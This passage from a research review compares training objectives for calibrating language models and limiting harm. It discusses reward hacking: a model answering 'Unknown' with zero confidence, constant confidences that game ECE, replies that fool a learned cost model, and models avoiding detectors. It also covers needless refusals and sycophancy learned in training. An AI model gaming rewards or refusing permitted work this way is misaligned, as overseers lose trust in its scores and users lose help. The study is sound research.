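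Tan and colleagues have the cleanest control, because their model wrote a confidence even when the reward depended only on correctness. They divided three of their four datasets by difficulty, which gives ten comparisons. Adding the Brier term lowered accuracy in nine of them, by at most 2.1 points. Doubling the weight on the Brier term took it past the safe limit of 1. Accuracy then fell almost to zero on one set of mathematics problems and from 21.0% to 9.6% on the hardest HotpotQA questions, but barely changed on another mathematics set. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence, the same loophole Damani and colleagues had produced in an artificial task.

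*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports the least favourable results for both methods. Its GRPO model scored 63.8%, or 60.2% when asked for its confidence. DCPO's accuracy fell from 62.2% after 80 training steps to 58.8% after 120, so it also ended below both baselines, while its ECE improved from 0.220 to 0.139. The drop in accuracy would be expected if confidence updates affect the reasoning, but the run could also have been unstable.

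Ni and colleagues' figure for RLCR probably overstates the cost of calibration. On AMC 2023, the untrained model scored 69.8%, while RLCR scored 64.8% after 40 steps, 68.3% after 80 and 63.5% after 120. RLCR was already below the untrained model at step 40, when its average stated confidence was still 92%. A gradual trade between accuracy and calibration would not produce this pattern, and neither would a reward that shrinks as confidence falls. A problem with the prompt or the output format seems more likely. Ni and colleagues were also testing their own rival method, as were Ma and colleagues and Lee and Lee.

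### A test that could settle it

Dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation may explain part of the disagreement. Damani et al. and Tan et al. found small losses in accuracy and do not divide by it. Ma et al. and Ni et al. found larger losses, and their GRPO formulas include the division.

This matters most when all eight answers to a hard question are wrong. Under RLCR, if seven answers state 2% confidence and one states 10%, the rewards are −0.0004 and −0.01. The division turns this small difference into advantages of +0.38 and −2.65. RLCR applies these advantages to every token of the reasoning, although they don't indicate which reasoning was better. DCPO would apply them only to the stated confidence. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation, and it cannot account for DCPO's own accuracy losses.

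A decisive experiment would train copies of one model in three ways:

1. on correctness alone, with the model writing a confidence that earns nothing,
2. on correctness minus the Brier score, applied to the whole response,
3. on the same two terms, with the Brier score applied only to the confidence tokens.

All three versions should use the same prompt, length limit and training questions, and researchers should run each with and without the normalising division. Using the Brier score in every run would remove the effect of absolute error. If only the second version loses accuracy, separation is worth having. If accuracy no longer drops once the division is removed, the division caused the drop. If the third version also loses accuracy, separating tokens within one network isn't enough to prevent it.

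The test set would have to be much larger than AIME. With accuracy near 50%, detecting a 2-point difference with 80% power takes roughly 10,000 independent answers per method, though fewer if all methods answer the same questions. Each version also needs several training runs, because adding test questions does not reduce the variation between runs.

### Taking confidence from outside the text

RLCR and DCPO both teach confidence by rewarding some of the numbers the model writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this training can use only confidence values the model already samples. If all eight responses to a question state 95%, the reward cannot favour a lower number, and separating the tokens does not help. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) proposes replacing the written number with a differentiable readout,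 an output that training can adjust directly by gradient.

CoCal, a method from Ni and colleagues, uses a second, much smaller network to estimate confidence. The language model is trained with ordinary GRPO, and its internal activity is saved for each response, along with whether the answer was right. The second network, which has four layers, then learns to predict correctness from that activity, using squared error. The language model never receives a calibration signal, so its accuracy necessarily stays at 63.8%. The second network's ECE was 0.096, compared with 0.105 for RLCR and 0.139 for DCPO in the same experiment. Its AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.86 and 0.83.

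In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, a classifier applied after training raised average ECE from 0.248 to 0.271, and they conclude that correction after training is insufficient. But the weakness was in their classifier rather than in post-hoc correction generally. The classifier received only token probabilities, and its training target was the average accuracy on the question, which is the same for right and wrong answers. When Ni and colleagues trained their own small network on fresh responses from the finished model, its ECE was 0.120 and its AUROC was 0.87.

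CoCal is close to a post-hoc correction, because its small network learned from saved records after GRPO had finished. It differs in that these records cover the whole of training, including many early mistakes. Using them saved 14 hours of sampling new responses and helped most on unfamiliar material. When Ni and colleagues tested the mathematics-trained models on factual questions, the better version of CoCal had an ECE of 0.104, compared with 0.176 for the matching network trained on fresh responses, 0.354 for RLCR and 0.483 for DCPO.

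Lee and Lee found less of an advantage for a separate estimator. On mathematics with Qwen3-8B, an external model trained afterwards separated right from wrong answers better than RLCR did (AUROC 0.83 vs. 0.76), but it did worse on other subjects (0.57 vs. 0.66).

A separate network needs access to the language model's internal activity, so outside users of a commercial model usually cannot build one. The network also leaves the language model's own output unchanged, including its stated confidence. When Ni and colleagues prompted their GRPO model for its confidence, the average was 97%, but 60% of its answers were correct.

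## Whether a lower penalty means a safer model

Each penalty in the combined objective measures a stand-in for the property that developers want. For example, a model can bring an invariance penalty close to zero by memorising its training data while still relying on the marks on its X-rays. A model can also score well on the usual measures of calibration and harm without being well calibrated or harmless.

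### A low ECE from a constant confidence

Forecaster A had an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero because it gave every patient the base rate. The same trick works on a modern image classifier. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) measured the accuracy of a vision transformer's top answers on 10,000 labelled photographs, then used that number as the confidence for every answer on 40,000 other photographs.

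| Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 9.4% | 0.227 | 0.65 |
| After temperature scaling | 85.1% | 2.6% | 0.220 | 0.57 |
| The same number every time | 85.1% | 0.2% | 0.275 | 1.45 |

The trick doesn't change the network's answers, so anyone comparing methods by accuracy and ECE alone would rank it first. Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that report mainly those two measures. But a constant confidence no longer shows which images the network finds hard, so a clinic that sends doubtful scans to a specialist couldn't tell which ones to send. The Brier score and cross-entropy both get worse as a result. Cross-entropy exaggerates the problem because Chidambaram and Ge spread the remaining 15% evenly over the other 999 classes, which contributes about 1.0 of the 1.45 cross-entropy.

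Training can unintentionally produce nearly the same result. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained a 30-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems with several calibration rewards. With one reward, for which the model stated its confidence before it began to reason, ECE fell from 0.137 to 0.023, but AUROC also fell, from 0.61 to 0.51, barely better than guessing. The model was right 82.8% of the time. Its Brier score was 0.143, almost the same as the 0.142 that a forecaster would get by stating 82.8% for every question. RLCR, the reward that subtracts a Brier score, gave the same model a slightly higher ECE of 0.029 but an AUROC of 0.81 and a Brier score of 0.110.

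RLCR can show a milder form of the problem. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered ECE but did not improve AUROC. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, a hard set of problems, than on the easier MATH-500, yet its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The paper attributes this to the confidence that models state before training, which was below 50% in fewer than 5% of answers from three untrained models. It proposes supervised training before reinforcement learning, on responses whose confidence targets cover the whole range evenly. Across 16 sets of questions, this improved both ECE and AUROC for all five reward methods tested, at about the same accuracy.

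### Calibration when the data change

A model calibrated on data like its training data may be badly calibrated on other data. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on realistic changes, such as mammograms from a different scanner or tissue slides with a different stain. They compared cross-entropy against label smoothing, focal loss and a penalty on very confident predictions.

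Without any correction after training, label smoothing combined with the confidence penalty gave the lowest ECE on changed data in seven of the eight tasks. On two of them, it halved the ECE of plain cross-entropy. After post-hoc correction, however, no training loss consistently beat cross-entropy. The most reliable corrections were fitted on the ordinary calibration images plus about a tenth as many unrelated photographs of textures, but they often made calibration worse on data like the training data. Roschewitz and colleagues did not test penalties computed from the gap between confidence and accuracy, such as ESD or MDCA, so their results don't show how well those penalties work on changed data.

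Ordinary temperature scaling cannot adjust for a change that was absent from the data used to fit it. In tests on satellite images reported in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a temperature fitted on clear images barely changed the ECE under heavy cloud, which was 0.403 with scaling and 0.400 without. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that, under severe changes, correction can make calibration worse for some recent image models. This could happen, for example, if a model is underconfident on ordinary images but overconfident on the changed ones, because a temperature fitted on the ordinary images would raise its confidence on both.

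Results for calibration during training are more encouraging. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a training method with a lower ECE than most competing methods on artificially corrupted photographs, at every level of corruption. Roschewitz and colleagues caution that findings on artificial corruptions do not always hold for real changes.

Finlay and colleagues tested their 30-billion-parameter model on three sets of questions far from its mathematics training. GPQA contains 198 hard science questions, and TriviaQA and SimpleQA contain factual questions. Their method, CALIBER, has the model state one confidence before reasoning and another after answering. Training rewards the first for matching the share of the group's answers that are right, and the second for matching whether that particular answer is right. Their version of DCPO keeps the original's mixed target but uses squared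 error and does not separate the tokens. The table gives ECE.

| Training | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.137 | 0.248 | 0.298 | 0.887 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.162 | 0.400 | 0.418 | 0.942 |
| RLCR | 0.029 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.437 |
| Simplified DCPO | 0.027 | 0.100 | 0.119 | 0.374 |
| CALIBER | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |

All three calibration rewards helped on unfamiliar questions, but their low ECE on mathematics poorly predicted how well each would do on those questions. On SimpleQA, every version was right only about 5% of the time. RLCR's ECE was 0.437, so if it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was still near 49%.

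A drop in accuracy can also go unnoticed until the model is tested on different kinds of questions. On mathematics, the model trained with RLCR had an accuracy within a percentage point of the one trained with the right-or-wrong reward, but on GPQA its accuracy was 42.8%, compared with 59.9% for the other model and 54.0% before training.

Finlay and colleagues also swapped CALIBER's two targets, so that each confidence learned from the other's target. On mathematics, the swapped version of a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model looked slightly better calibrated than the original, with an ECE of 0.024 against 0.028. On SimpleQA it was much worse, with an ECE of 0.529 against 0.296. Someone who tested only on familiar questions would therefore have chosen the worse objective.

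### Knowing the odds and acting on them

Suppose an agent managing a company's files gives each command it proposes a 98% chance of working as intended. If 98% of them do, the agent is perfectly calibrated. If the other 2% delete customer records, the agent should ask before running any of these commands, but a calibration reward is the same whether it asks or not.

An agent with an incentive to weigh its confidence against the possible harm may still not do so. *I-CALM* (2026), a paper on teaching models when to abstain, cites evidence that current models may fail to use their stated confidence sensibly when deciding whether to answer. Some answers are also harmful because they are correct, so a model that is justifiably 95% sure of its instructions for making a poison is more dangerous than one whose instructions are wrong half the time.

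### Over-optimising a learned cost model

Expected harm accounts for severity, which calibration doesn't measure, but for free text developers usually have to estimate that harm with a cost model. Training then favors replies that the cost model scores as harmless, including some harmful ones that it has scored wrongly.

A hypothetical model writes three kinds of reply. About 90% are ordinary, with a harm of 1, and 10% are careful, with a harm of 0.2. The cost model scores both correctly. The third kind, one reply in 1,000, has wording that causes the cost model to give it a score of 0, although its true harm is 3. The system samples N replies and keeps the one with the lowest score.

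| Replies sampled | Average score | Average true harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 1.97 |

At first, the score and the true harm fall together because selection mostly favors careful replies. Later, it mostly favors replies whose harm the cost model underestimates. The score keeps falling throughout, so the score alone is not enough to tell when to stop.

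In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect for reward models, which developers fit to human comparisons in the same way as cost models. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. As optimisation against a smaller model increased, the gold score rose, flattened and then fell. Larger language models over-optimised about as much as small ones. Penalising distance from the starting model did not measurably raise the gold score at a given distance.

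Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far more comparisons could push back the turning point. In their theoretical model, the true quality of replies is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the improvement over the starting model is at most

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K measures how far the trained model has moved from its starting behaviour, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given reply suits a given prompt. For best-of-N sampling, K is log N − (N − 1)/N. If p is 1%, then with 600 comparisons the limit on improvement is 2.3σ, and sampling more than about 35 replies cannot raise that limit. With 300,000 comparisons, 500 times as many, the limit is 4.2σ, which is less than twice as high.

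They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they sampled up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score at any N. With the smallest reward models, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while M explained 57.1%. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is uncertain, but under both, the benefit of adding comparisons shrinks quickly. Nobody knows how closely the gold model's scores reflect the harm that people would suffer.

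The same pattern appears when a language model does the scoring during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model trained to satisfy written lists of criteria, with one model as the judge. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge from another model family also graded the replies. The independent judge's score rose and then fell, while the training judge's score kept improving. The paper's remedy is to leave out a random selection of the criteria at each step, so that the model cannot settle on satisfying a fixed list.

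Another remedy is to collect new comparisons on the trained model's own replies and refit the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that over-optimisation shrank with each round, but the improvement levelled off after three rounds. The problem extends beyond cost models, since penalising any detector's signal can teach a model to avoid the detector while keeping the behaviour it was meant to detect.

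### Refusal as the easiest way to lower harm

A model can also lower its measured harm by refusing requests, which requires no deception. A refusal is short, easy to learn and almost never harmful in itself. Refusing every request with zero confidence also incurs no calibration or invariance penalty, so only the prediction loss or a helpfulness reward discourages it.

How much a model refuses depends on the training prompts as well as on λ. Suppose that answering a suspicious-looking request scores 1 for helpfulness, and that answering a harmful one also incurs a penalty of λ = 2. If 80% of the suspicious requests in training are harmful, answering them scores 1 − 0.8 · 2 = −0.6 on average, so a model that cannot tell the harmful ones from the harmless ones learns to refuse them all. If only 20% are harmful in everyday use, answering them would score +0.6 on average. This mismatch between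 training and use is likely because developers tend to collect dangerous prompts for safety training.

How much helpfulness a model loses when it is made safer depends on the method and the model. Irpan and colleagues' same-answer training blocked far more jailbreaks than matching internal activity did, but it also caused more needless refusals. Safe RLHF made Mistral-7B, but not Llama-3.1-8B, much less helpful than rival methods did. OpenAI's safe-completions mostly improved both safety and helpfulness.

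An error in the cost model could add to needless refusals. Pandit and colleagues argue that Safe RLHF's method of fitting the cost model pushes the scores of safe replies too far. In their example, the cost model already gives a safe reply −0.92 and an unsafe one 2.61, but they calculate a large training loss of 12.2. That figure appears to be a mistake, because when the more harmful reply is placed first, as the method requires, the total loss from the comparison and the two safety labels is only 0.44. The lockpicking reply that Safe RLHF's cost model misjudged is better evidence for their concern.

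The evidence is mixed on whether safety training also weakens abilities unrelated to refusing. Irpan and colleagues' training against sycophancy did not lower the models' exam scores, but an experiment with limited alignment data found a consistent trade-off.

### Selective Generalization

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues looked for objectives that let a model learn a task without picking up bad behaviour elsewhere. They limited themselves to a set of examples of good behaviour less than a quarter the size of the training data, and these examples did not cover the situations where the bad behaviour would appear. Developers face the same problem, because they cannot write examples for every situation a model will meet.

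Their first experiment builds on an effect called emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. They trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice and tried to keep it well behaved on every other subject, using about 300 helpful, honest and harmless replies as examples. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 100. Any answer below 80 counted as misaligned, because Qwen3-8B never scored lower before this training.

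In the second experiment, they trained Gemma 2B to find greatest common divisors. In some training examples, a user asked for confirmation of an answer, which was always correct. The model's arithmetic improved, but it also became more sycophantic, confirming users' false claims about mathematics, capital cities and medicine even when it could give the right answer. The examples of good behaviour showed an assistant correcting false claims about capital cities.

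They compared seven methods:

- mixing the good examples into the training data, with or without extra weight
- a penalty for departing from the original model's word probabilities on the good examples
- a penalty for changing the model's internal activity on them
- removing the part of each task update that affects the loss on them
- DPO on pairs of good and bad replies
- Safe LoRA, which restricts changes to the parameters to a direction associated with safety
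- O-LoRA, which keeps the parameter changes for the two kinds of data at right angles

Simply mixing in the good examples failed. In the medical experiment, it made general behaviour slightly worse. Giving those examples enough weight to prevent the bad behaviour reduced performance on the task and on related skills. The penalty on changes in word probabilities did better:

L = L_task + λ · (average KL divergence from the original model on the good examples)

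In the medical experiment, this penalty and DPO gave the best combinations of task performance and general behaviour, though every method still involved a trade-off between the two. In the arithmetic experiment, removing conflicting updates did best and both penalties on departures from the original model did well, but the results varied widely across six runs. Safe LoRA and O-LoRA did poorly.

Azarbal and colleagues had success with a KL penalty, while Gao and colleagues found no gain from one, but they used it for different purposes. Gao and colleagues used it to limit how far a model moved while being trained on a flawed reward. Azarbal and colleagues apply it to examples where the original model already behaves well, so it preserves behavior known to be good.

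None of the methods removed the need for relevant examples. In the arithmetic experiment, only examples about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on that subject. In a simpler test, Azarbal and colleagues taught a model to assign colours to points according to a trigger word, then reversed the rule for words describing positive emotions. Accuracy on every other category of word dropped to zero. Adding examples with one word from another category, such as a food, restored the right answers for that word but for few others, even in the same category. With five words, the improvement began to spread to other categories. A developer who measured the penalty only on the added word would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

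### Training a model so that its failures are predictable

A test of practical size may also contain no rare failures. In 2025 Jones and colleagues proposed estimating them from less serious cases. They give each test prompt a risk score, take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of how often prompts exceed it. They then extend the line to predict the highest score among many more prompts.

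If a prompt makes a model leak a secret with probability p, its score is −log(−log p). Suppose one prompt in 100 scores above −2, a leak probability of 0.06%, and one in 1,000 scores above −1.5, a leak probability of 1.1%. The line then predicts that one prompt in 10,000 will score above −1 (6.6%) and one in 100,000 above −0.5 (19%).

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, show that this method usually predicts too much risk, which is the safer error. It can predict far too little if a rare and dangerous kind of prompt is missing from the test but turns up in use. They therefore train the model to make the forecast accurate, using the forecastability loss:

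L = Σⱼ wⱼ · (predicted score at rank j − actual score at rank j)²

Each step randomly splits a pool of prompts into a small test set, which produces the line, and a large deployment set, which provides the actual scores. The weights wⱼ give every order of magnitude of deployment size equal importance.

Minimising this loss by itself often made the model worse. A forecast of bad failures is accurate if the failures are that bad, and the easiest way to make the forecast accurate was often to raise the risk. In one illustrative run, the line fitted before training predicted a worst leak probability of 35% for a new password, but the actual figure was 93%. After training, both were 98%. In their main experiments, Schwarzer and Niekum block every update that would raise a prompt's risk and add a penalty for departing from the original model.

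In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B had to keep a password secret. Most prompts were ordinary attempts to extract it. A few ended in character strings that an algorithm had optimised to make the model leak, and these prompts were so rare that the test set almost never contained one. Schwarzer and Niekum compared their method with ordinary supervised training to reduce leaks, and with a correction to the forecast that left the model unchanged. They tested each method on passwords the models had not trained on, with ten runs each.

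Both kinds of training made the worst leak about 10⁴⁰ times less likely. The forecastability loss changed the model's behaviour on ordinary conversations less than a hundredth as much as supervised training did. It also reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold, or 75-fold with the correction added, while none of the alternatives reached 20-fold. Because the errors are squared, a 60-fold reduction means the typical error in the logarithm of the leak probability shrank about eightfold.

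The second experiment used a small network that steers through an 8 × 8 grid towards a goal. About one layout in 700 was full of traps. The table compares the results, averaged over 30 runs, with those of the network before this training.

| Method | Return on ordinary tasks | Worst-case regret | Forecast error | Forecast error with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction alone | unchanged | unchanged | – | 6 times smaller |
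| Supervised training | 1.18 times higher | 2.6 times smaller | 15 times smaller | 26 times smaller |
| Forecastability loss | 1.27 times higher | 3.5 times smaller | 14 times smaller | 52 times smaller |

Regret is how much worse the network did than the best possible route. Here the forecastability loss improved the forecast more than supervised training did, but only after correction.

These are good results on small, artificial problems. In a trial with an 8-billion-parameter model, the methods ranked in the same order but the improvement was smaller. The greater limitation is that the training pools contained the rare dangerous cases. The tests used a new password with a familiar kind of attack, so the experiments do not show that a model would fail predictably under an attack its developers had never thought of.

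### What an evaluation should count

A fair test of a combined objective would use measures, judges and data not used in training. For calibration, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) uses the Brier score and log-loss as its main measures and ECE only as a supporting one, so that a constant forecast cannot look strong. Mathematics problems alone did not expose the weaknesses of RLCR and of CALIBER's swapped version, but testing on unfamiliar subjects would have.

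Judges independent of the cost model should grade harm. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks the training judge against three leading models from different developers and relies on their unanimous verdict on each criterion. Such models may still share blind spots, so people should grade at least a sample. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends human judgements on held-out cases, prompts written to provoke failures, safety tests and calibration checks. The test should also include harmless requests that look dangerous and count refusals of them as failures. Repeating the independent grading during training would show when the true score peaks.

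The number of replies tested limits what these measurements can establish. If 3,000 independent replies contain no serious harm, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. A service that handles a million similar requests a day could still cause hundreds of serious harms daily. Ruling out a rate of one in a million by counting alone would take about three million replies with no serious harm.
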